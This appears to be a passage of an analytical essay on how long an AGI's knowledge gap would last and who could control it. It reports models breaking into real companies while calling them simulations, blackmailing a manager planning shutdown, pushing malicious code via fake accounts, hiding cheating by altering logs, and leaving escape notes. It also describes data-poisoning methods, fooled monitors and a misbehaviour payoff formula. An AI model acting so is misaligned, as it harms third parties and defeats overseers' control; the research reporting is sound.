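Other errors show up only when somebody acts. A bridge that has carried farm carts for fifty years may collapse under the weight of artillery, and even an honest witness couldn't have warned the general, because nobody had taken artillery across it before.

### A plan with ten assumptions

A plan that needs 20 independent facts, each 95 per cent certain, has only about a 36 per cent chance of success. If it rests on ten such assumptions instead, the chance that all of them hold is:

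0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each must be about 99 per cent likely to be true for the plan to have a 90 per cent chance of success (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An overconfident planner might be 95 per cent sure of each assumption but right only 85 per cent of the time. It would put the plan's chance of success at about 60 per cent, when the real chance is about 20 per cent.

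The table shows how the 60 per cent changes with the structure of the plan.

| Structure of the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten independent assumptions, no backups | 60% |
| All ten rest on one source, so they are all right or all wrong | 95% |
| Each assumption has a backup with its own independent 95% chance | 98% |
| Each has a backup that fails whenever the original does | 60% |
| The planner can test five assumptions with steps it can undo, and correct any that are false | 77% |

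If all ten assumptions depend on a single source, the plan has only one way to fail, but an error in that source would make them all false at once and undermine any backup that relies on it. Independent errors are easier to survive. In the first row, nearly four-fifths of the failures involve only one false assumption, so a plan with enough slack to absorb any single error would succeed about 91 per cent of the time.

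The last row leaves out the drawbacks of testing, and tests usually have some when someone is trying to stop the plan. The general can send a patrol across the bridge and call it back, but the enemy may see the patrol and guess where the army is going. The general can't undo an open attack, so the assumptions about how the enemy will respond to one are likely to be among the five that remain untested.

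### Planted facts and poisoned data

Language models have been poor at noticing plausible false information. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou asked six leading models more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave them documents that sometimes contained a wrong answer. Models that could answer correctly without the document adopted its wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time. They adopted slightly wrong figures more often than absurd ones, and were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when they were less confident in their own. This is discouraging for terrain knowledge, because a model usually has no earlier information about, for example, a particular factory's spare capacity against which to check a false report.

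In the same year Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed with one another. The models' answers mostly agreed with whichever page matched the question most closely, and depended little on things that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Newer models probably do better in both experiments, but anyone planting a lie can also use a newer model to write it.

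An opponent can even plant material before the system exists, by putting documents on public web pages that developers later use for training. Researchers call this *data poisoning*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger body of honest text did not dilute the poison. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

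A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The models in this experiment learned to write gibberish after a secret phrase, which is a habit rather than a false belief, and they were probably much smaller than today's leading models. But research on false beliefs has found a similar problem. In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. The researchers caught about 92 per cent of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a separate database of medical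 facts.

In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents and found that the models often came to treat a false claim much as they treated real knowledge, but that claims contradicting basic facts about the world took hold less firmly. An opponent would therefore find it much easier to persuade an AGI that a certain warehouse is empty than that water flows uphill.

### Knowing when it is being tested

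A system's beliefs about its own situation are especially hard to check, because its developers control nearly everything it sees. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a clear case. A model assigned to research difficult questions on the web worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test, and obtained the answers.

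Models seem to recognise tests more often than they used to. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 2 per cent of the time before further training and 20.6 per cent afterwards. Anthropic now also looks for awareness that its models don't put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the share of audit conversations in which a model's internal state linked the suspicion of a test to a choice it made: 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. These figures measure something different from the 2025 ones, so they don't continue the same trend. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by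 how much.

Other experiments suggest that models often behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from only one task.

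Anthropic found something similar inside an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report. In a staged scenario, the model could have blackmailed a manager who planned to switch it off, but it never did. Before it answered, internal patterns associated with "fake" and "fictional" became active. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes blackmailed the manager.

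Developers therefore have trouble telling whether a model behaves well in general or only because it has guessed that it is being tested. During a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic accepts in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

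But a high rate of suspicion doesn't show that a model is good at telling tests from real use. All these cases were tests, so a model that always assumed it was being tested would have been right every time. A fair measure has to include real use too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Current models may well do better than people.

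### Real companies mistaken for an exercise

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they could in fact reach the real internet. They interpreted what they found there in different ways:

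- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 briefly suspected that it had reached the real internet, then decided that it was in an elaborate imitation. It even took the date on the computers' clocks, in 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the scene.
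- An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. Much later it recognised a real company and stopped.

In July Anthropic said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer study, it conceded that what the models had written did not justify such a strong claim. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, without the history, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions, called it part of the simulation in 72 per cent, and ignored the question in the rest. For the research model, in the period when it was actively trying to find out whether it was in a simulation, fresh copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence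 to be real, while the model had treated new evidence as real in 31 per cent of its actions.

The 79 per cent would mean less if fresh copies also called most simulated evidence real. Still, the difference is large, and Bayes's rule shows how a reasoner can go wrong in this way. Suppose a model starts out 95 per cent sure that the internet it sees is fake, then meets ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet. None is convincing alone, but together they should raise the probability that the internet is real to about 98 per cent. A model that explains away each clue and returns to its starting belief will remain 95 per cent sure that the internet is fake. The clues the models saw were not fully independent, however, since a good enough replica would produce all of them. The research model also found some genuine oddities, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast.

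It isn't clear that Mythos 5's actions depended on what it believed. The researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its most harmful plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. With these signs added, the model said its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when the data it received included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave weak signs of doubts that it had not written down.

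The research model may have backed off by luck. When replayed from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. In a fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside machine after trying eight times to quit a task that had become impossible. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it never said that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

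Anthropic attributes much of this to reasoning that is biased towards finishing the task. An AGI with the same bias could be wrong about its situation even with all the evidence it needed. Newer Claude models show less of the bias in Anthropic's tests, but those tests are simulations, and the company is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

### Would doubt make it cautious?

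In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that this kind of uncertainty might restrain an AI. If it can't rule out that it is in a simulation, it has to consider that someone may be watching who would reward it for behaving well or switch it off for behaving badly. It might then behave well even if there were no simulation.

Let q be the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation, L what it would lose if it misbehaved in one, and G what it would gain by misbehaving in the real world. Misbehaving pays, on average, only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, which is the same as:

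q < G / (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the AI should hold back once it thinks it is more likely than not to be in a simulation. If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, it should hold back once it thinks the chance is 10 per cent.

An AI with very large goals might act even if it strongly suspects that it is in a simulation. If control of the real world is worth 999 times what it could lose in a simulation, it should take the risk unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it is in one. It also has to guess what the people running the simulation would punish. Mythos 5, for example, thought it was in an exercise whose designers wanted it to break in, and that the victims were part of the exercise. An AI that believes this expects to lose nothing in a simulation (L = 0 in the formula), so suspecting that it is in one, however strongly, gives it no reason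 to hold back.

The experiments fit both halves of this argument. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it learned that the test was about its behaviour, but in the security exercises the idea of a simulation served as an excuse to continue. The restraint Bostrom describes would also weaken as the AI got better at telling tests from reality. An AI that expected to find out soon whether it was being tested could behave well until it was sure, which would delay any harmful action without preventing it.

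### Can copies check one another?

A system that can run thousands of copies of itself could ask them to check its beliefs. If each copy is wrong about 5 per cent of questions, and their errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. But the copies have the same weights, so they share any errors the weights cause. If these errors account for four of the five percentage points, perhaps because of poisoned training data, a majority of even a million copies will be wrong at least 4 per cent of the time.

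Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

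Copies are more useful when the error comes from something that happened during a particular run. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same weights as the original but had not spent hours committed to a plan, and they read the evidence very differently. Compaction, which summarised the model's context twice during the run, did not reliably have the same effect. After the first summary, the model almost stopped admitting that it might be affecting real systems, and after the second it admitted this about 40 per cent of the time.

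A checker can also adopt the error of the copy it is checking. When Anthropic ran one kind of automated monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it raised no alarm. An AGI would get more independent second opinions by giving each copy the raw evidence and withholding its own conclusion. This would help if the AGI had misread the evidence, but not if the evidence itself were false. A thousand copies reading the same forged stock list would all conclude that the warehouse was empty until one of them got somebody to look inside.

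## How long would the gap last?

Published estimates of the gap range from days to decades. Much of the difference comes from different assumptions about the AGI's ability and goal. The gap also depends on what the AGI needs to learn. Getting somebody to look inside a warehouse may take an hour, while finding out whether a new kind of factory works can take years.

| Estimate | Assumed ability | Assumed goal |
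|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Learns much faster than people, and from fewer examples | Skill in fields where records and computers are enough, such as software security |
| Months | Has read and understood the whole public record | A project that needs only a few short experiments |
| Years | Can do the work of human researchers, in enormous numbers | New technology that somebody has to test and manufacture |
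| Decades | Very capable, but no more so than people who use AI | A transformation of the whole economy |

### From days to years

The shortest estimate, of days or weeks, draws on Sotala's work on expertise, which doesn't rule out a gap that short. He thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security mostly by reading and practising on a computer. Physics would probably need new experiments, but an AI could ignore physics and rely on whatever it learns fastest. It also wouldn't need a complete plan before it acted. Expert game players can't work out a winning strategy before the first move either, and they win by adapting to the game better than their opponents.

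This makes such a short gap possible for some goals, but not necessarily likely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on Bostrom's book, objects to his suggestion that an AI might pass through the whole human range of intelligence in days or weeks. Bostrom argues that the range is narrow, and the essay replies that this doesn't mean an AI would cross it quickly. Bostrom also described a "content overhang", in which an AI learns to read well and then suddenly absorbs everything people have written. Pretrained models do most of that reading before they are close to AGI, so it is no longer a likely source of a sudden jump.

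The case for months assumes the same reading, followed by some experiments. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), an otherwise sceptical article, accepts that the scientific literature must hold many insights that nobody has noticed because nobody can read it all. An AGI might see, for example, that a drug which failed against one illness could work against another. The information scientist Don Swanson made a similar connection in 1986, when he combined two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. A small clinical trial published three years later supported him. An AGI could make such a connection in minutes, but testing it would still require patients to take the treatment for weeks.

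Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, expect a longer process with much larger results. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which is close to Amodei's estimate for biology. They start from the amount of research work that AI systems can do:

growth in AI research effort = 10 (efficiency) × 2.5 (computing hardware) = 25 times a year

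Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If current trends continue, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now once AI effort matches human effort.

But progress would not necessarily keep pace with research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be largest in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The largest of the wartime uranium plants took nearly two years to build, so at that pace it would have had to be ready in about ten weeks. Better physicists could have saved a lot of time on the bomb's design but much less on the plant's construction.

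### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The fullest case that the gap would last decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet as important but "normal" technologies. They mean that AI will change society through the same slow stages as earlier technologies, and that people can and should stay in control of it. The essay is therefore partly a recommendation, not only a forecast.

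| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | They crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products | A product has to be reliable in real use, not just capable in a test |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | They have to learn how, and to avoid the risks |
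| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and customs change to suit it | Many people have to agree on the changes |

The main example of slow innovation is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from self-play in hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. But this took more than two decades because a mistake could kill someone, so each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

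Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in other industries. Since organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, a system may have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Gaining new knowledge about medicine or economic policy this way means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that societies will not and should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

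Some errors come to light only in use. The sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals counted whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis as one of its inputs. That made its predictions look good in old records but didn't help a doctor who had not yet made the diagnosis. However, this is weaker evidence about an AGI than about the tool's makers, because a careful reader could have spotted the mistake from the list of inputs without seeing the tool in use.

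The evidence on diffusion comes from electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power raised measured productivity very little. Factory owners gained little by switching to it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers. Different industries had to experiment to find the best arrangements.

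The forecast also depends on a limit to AI ability. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since caught up with individual superforecasters on short-range questions and out-argued champion debaters. Neither result refutes the prediction, because the superforecasters worked largely alone and nobody being persuaded had more than £1 at stake. But the results make human performance seem less like a limit on what AI can do.

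Even if they are right about the economy, the knowledge gap wouldn't necessarily last for decades. An AGI could act effectively on a large scale long before every hospital and factory had reorganised, just as a few firms grew rich from electricity before most others had rebuilt. The essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. The forecast of decades applies most directly to an AGI whose plan needs most of society to cooperate.

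### Do the fastest users set the pace?

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones will set the pace. AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most in the project's scenario. AI companies face few regulations and already use their own latest models.

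The group also argues that AI is easier to adopt than earlier technologies because people can use it much as they would a human assistant. A hospital that bought an older prediction tool needed meetings, contracts and training, but a doctor can describe a treatment plan to a chatbot and ask what is missing. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to rearrange jobs to suit earlier machines. Cautious firms might then have to adopt AI too or lose business to bolder ones.

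Both sides cite surveys of doctors. The AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The surveys evidently counted different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot's answer changed a doctor's decision.

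The dispute about self-driving cars is more relevant to the gap. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If people can learn from so little practice, the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently past AI systems learned, and a better learner might need much less time. The comparison somewhat understates how much learning a teenager needs, since they have already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, but an AGI might start with much of that knowledge.

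Learning to drive safely and proving it are different tasks, though. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

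A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would need less than seven weeks, but somebody would have to allow that many unproven cars onto the roads. Much of the delay in such cases comes from having to convince other people. An AGI that didn't care about their permission could act without the proof, but it would run the same risk of being wrong.

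The AI Futures Project disagrees most deeply with Narayanan and Kapoor about recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. It expects this process to begin within about ten years and to make today's judgements about AI's limits worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the system, so a better technical design would not remove them. A redesigned AI would still have to wait for a clinical trial or a change in the law. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

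### What the adoption data show

A study that both sides discuss found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the figure at 62 per cent by May 2026, although people may not notice or report AI built into other software. Only 20 per cent of Americans had adopted personal computers within three years of when they reached the mass market. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

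Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that the number of users doesn't show how little many of them use it. In the 2024 study, AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, which is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use has probably grown since then, but the effect on the economy is still hard to see. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence for the economy as a whole.

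Employment fits the slow view so far. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that jobs and wages for radiologists are still rising, although in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform them within five years. Thompson also quotes Chollet's claim that AI cannot yet fully do any job that existed in 2022. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that use spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that the two still understate how much AI will change.

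The figures support the AI Futures Project's view that people start using AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations are slow to change as a result. Fast adoption may matter more for the knowledge gap than for productivity. ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and a system can learn something about people's work from a two-minute question even if the answer saves nobody any time. It learns much less about how a particular ministry makes decisions, because it would have to be part of the ministry's daily work to learn that.

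### When does the clock start?

The gap begins when somebody builds an AGI, so anything its predecessors learned and passed on shortens it. Suppose that for five years before the first AGI, slightly less capable models from the same developer have answered customers, ordered supplies and planned shifts in thousands of firms. The AGI could start with the procedures and notes those models built up, and its users would already have connected it to their systems. There might be no gap for the work those models did. This depends on the developer being allowed to keep what the models learned, and many contracts would forbid that.

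An AGI that appears suddenly inside a laboratory would start with much less knowledge of the world. In *AI 2027* the decisive progress happens within one company, where AI systems do AI research. They would know that company's software and computers extremely well, but they wouldn't learn how a shipping firm handles a strike by training neural networks. Second Thoughts mentions the possible reply that a superhuman programmer might have general skills that help it learn other fields without much feedback. Those skills would speed up the learning, but the AGI would still have to do it after it was built.

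If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can advance only by learning from each wave of use, most of the slow learning will happen before AGI exists. The wait for AGI would then be long, but the gap afterwards could be short. Those who expect AGI to arrive suddenly have to accept that it would have more to learn at the start, and can only argue that it would learn quickly.

Real development will probably fall in between. Developers already sell their models widely and use them privately for research. A new model can be much more capable than its predecessor but start with only its predecessor's records. If the last jump to AGI were large, some of those records would be about tasks that no longer mattered, and nobody would have tried the AGI's new abilities outside the laboratory.

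### A simple estimate

For any particular goal, the gap depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, after removing the steps whose results the AGI already knows. Engineers use the same idea to plan building projects and call the longest chain the critical path. For each chain:

time remaining = Σ uᵢ × nᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is how long one attempt at step i takes, nᵢ is how many attempts the step needs, and uᵢ is 1 if the AGI still has to find out the result and 0 if it already knows it. The gap is the largest of these totals.

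The following three cases use invented numbers, which only illustrate the method:

- Earning money through software. The AGI takes a day to write its products, three one-week trials to find one that people will buy, and a month to see whether they renew.
- Running a large organisation. It takes a week to read the files, three months to watch how the work is really done, and two six-month trials to find a reorganisation that helps.
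- Building a new industrial technology, such as a new kind of battery. It takes three two-month rounds of laboratory tests, 12 months to build a small production line, three two-month rounds to adjust the line, and 24 months to build a full-size plant and see whether it works.

The second column of the table is for an AGI that appears suddenly and has to go through every step. The third is for an AGI so skilled that every trial succeeds at the first attempt. The last is for an AGI with ordinary skill but useful predecessors. They have already sold similar software, they know the organisation so well that one trial is enough, and their work in battery factories reduces the adjustments to one round.

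| Goal | Sudden AGI | Every trial succeeds | Useful predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money through software | 52 days | 38 days | 1 day |
| Running a large organisation | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Building a new battery | 48 months | 40 months | 44 months |

With these numbers, useful predecessors remove nearly all of the gap for software but only a twelfth for the battery, because nobody has made that battery before. Extra skill also helps least with the battery, since most of the project's time is spent building things. Other assumptions would change the figures but probably not the order of the three goals.

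Money and copies of the AGI can shorten some of the steps. The AGI could try all three software products in the same week, which would save two weeks. It could also avoid the monthly renewals by taking programming jobs that pay on completion. Reorganisations are harder to test in parallel, because three at once in the same organisation would interfere with one another and nobody could tell which had worked.

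Shortening the longest chain may also leave another chain as the longest. Suppose the battery must pass a three-year durability test, which starts after the laboratory tests and runs while workers build the factories. This testing chain takes 42 months, so it doesn't lengthen the gap while the factory chain takes 48. If the AGI built the full-size plant in 12 months instead of 24, the factory chain would fall to 36 months, but the gap would fall only to 42. The AGI could then save more time only by finding a reliable early sign of wear, or by selling batteries that might fail before the durability test was finished.

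An ambitious plan may combine all three goals, and the gap would then last as long as the slowest essential part takes. On these figures, an AGI that needed only money and computers could be ready within weeks. One that needed its own factories would take years, unless it could buy existing ones or persuade their owners to cooperate.

### How fast could robots and industry expand?

An AGI would need robots and factories on a very large scale to be independent of people. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, extremely small machines might copy themselves within days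 or weeks. Such speeds are physically possible, since fruit fly populations can double their total mass in one to three days, but nobody knows how to build a comparable machine.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the second stage would go, using government statistics. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the machines and buildings each one uses. An aluminium smelter needs machinery, for example, and a machinery maker needs aluminium. He calculates that if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

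The economy grows slowly today, on this account, because a new factory is useless without workers to staff it. Robots would remove that limit and be cheap. If one costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks:

$30,000 / ($30 × 24 hours) ≈ 42 days

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a more technical post on the same calculation, allows firms to change their production methods. Its central estimate is a growth rate, g, of 1 to 2 per year, so output would double every four to eight months (the doubling time is ln 2 / g).

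These speeds apply to an economy that already consists of robots and the factories that make them. Binder expects the transition from today's economy to be slower. There are few autonomous robots yet, and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce, so total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

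A Nautilus article argues that building a large robot workforce would take decades at best. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who imagined robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert. The article objects that making many more robots requires making more of every component, and that plans need human approval, which is slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next particle collider.

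Binder's method answers the first half of this objection, because input-output tables count the components and the components of those components. It doesn't address approval. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, since a country that banned the robots would fall far behind one that allowed them. That may be true over 20 years, but an AGI waiting for its first factory could lose several years to planning disputes.

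Other objections concern particular bottlenecks. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. The essential industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the economy can keep growing. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy is the tightest bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspected that advanced chips would be a tighter one, although he thought a fairly fast expansion was likely anyway. Binder argues that tasks robots can't do would matter less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed.

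All these calculations leave out terrain knowledge. The tables record how much electricity and ore a smelter buys, but not what its operators know about keeping it running. Binder assumes an AGI that can do any human job competently, and expects fitting it into the economy to take a few years at most. He calls that delay a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which is reasonable for someone forecasting the economy of 2060. But those few years account for most of the time the knowledge gap would last. The delay would mainly affect the first factory of each kind, because robots in the second could start with what robots in the first had learned.

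## Who would be in control during the gap?

A delay of a few years could decide who controls the first AGI, even though it hardly matters to a forecast of the economy in 2060. During that time, its developers may notice that something is wrong and switch it off, or a rival company may finish its own AGI. The outcome depends on how long the knowledge gap is compared with two other periods. The *response time* is how long people take to notice that an AI system is acting wrongly and intervene. The *lead* is how many months or years one AI developer is ahead of the next.

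The gap can be longer or shorter than each of these, which gives four cases. The gaps in the table are invented, but the response times and the lead come from real events and rankings.

| Gap and response time | Gap and lead | Who is favoured | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap is shorter | Gap is shorter | The AI, or whoever directs it, which can act before anyone stops it or catches up | Gap 1 week, response time 12 days, lead 7 weeks |
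| Gap is longer | Gap is shorter | The leading developer and its government, who can intervene while rivals are still behind | Gap 5 weeks, response time 12 days, lead 7 weeks |
| Gap is shorter | Gap is longer | No single system, because rivals build their own AGIs before the first can act, though people may be slow to stop any of them | Gap 10 weeks, response time 12 weeks, lead 7 weeks |
| Gap is longer | Gap is longer | People in general, who have time to intervene and more than one AGI to call on | Gap 1 year, response time 12 days, lead 7 weeks |

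Estimates of the gap run from days to decades, so any of the four rows is possible. The evidence about the other two durations is better.

### How long are leads and response times?

Epoch AI's data give two approximate measures of one developer's lead over another. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A model that reaches the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities stays there for a median of seven weeks. The next model at the top may come from the same company, which would make that company's lead longer than seven weeks. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models.

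One such model was mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented case of how long a developer takes to respond. The timeline combines OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* with a Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins during a test at OpenAI |
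| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its models, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents may have been the attackers |
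| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI took 12 days to suspect its own agents and 21 days to shut down the last version. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face could see the damage, while OpenAI first had to discover that it had a problem.

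There had been earlier warnings. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, cites people who said that an agent had already left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters also reports that tests run so fast and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies, but later accepted that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Forlini reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had altered records of their earlier activity so that the test's scoring system would not catch them cheating.

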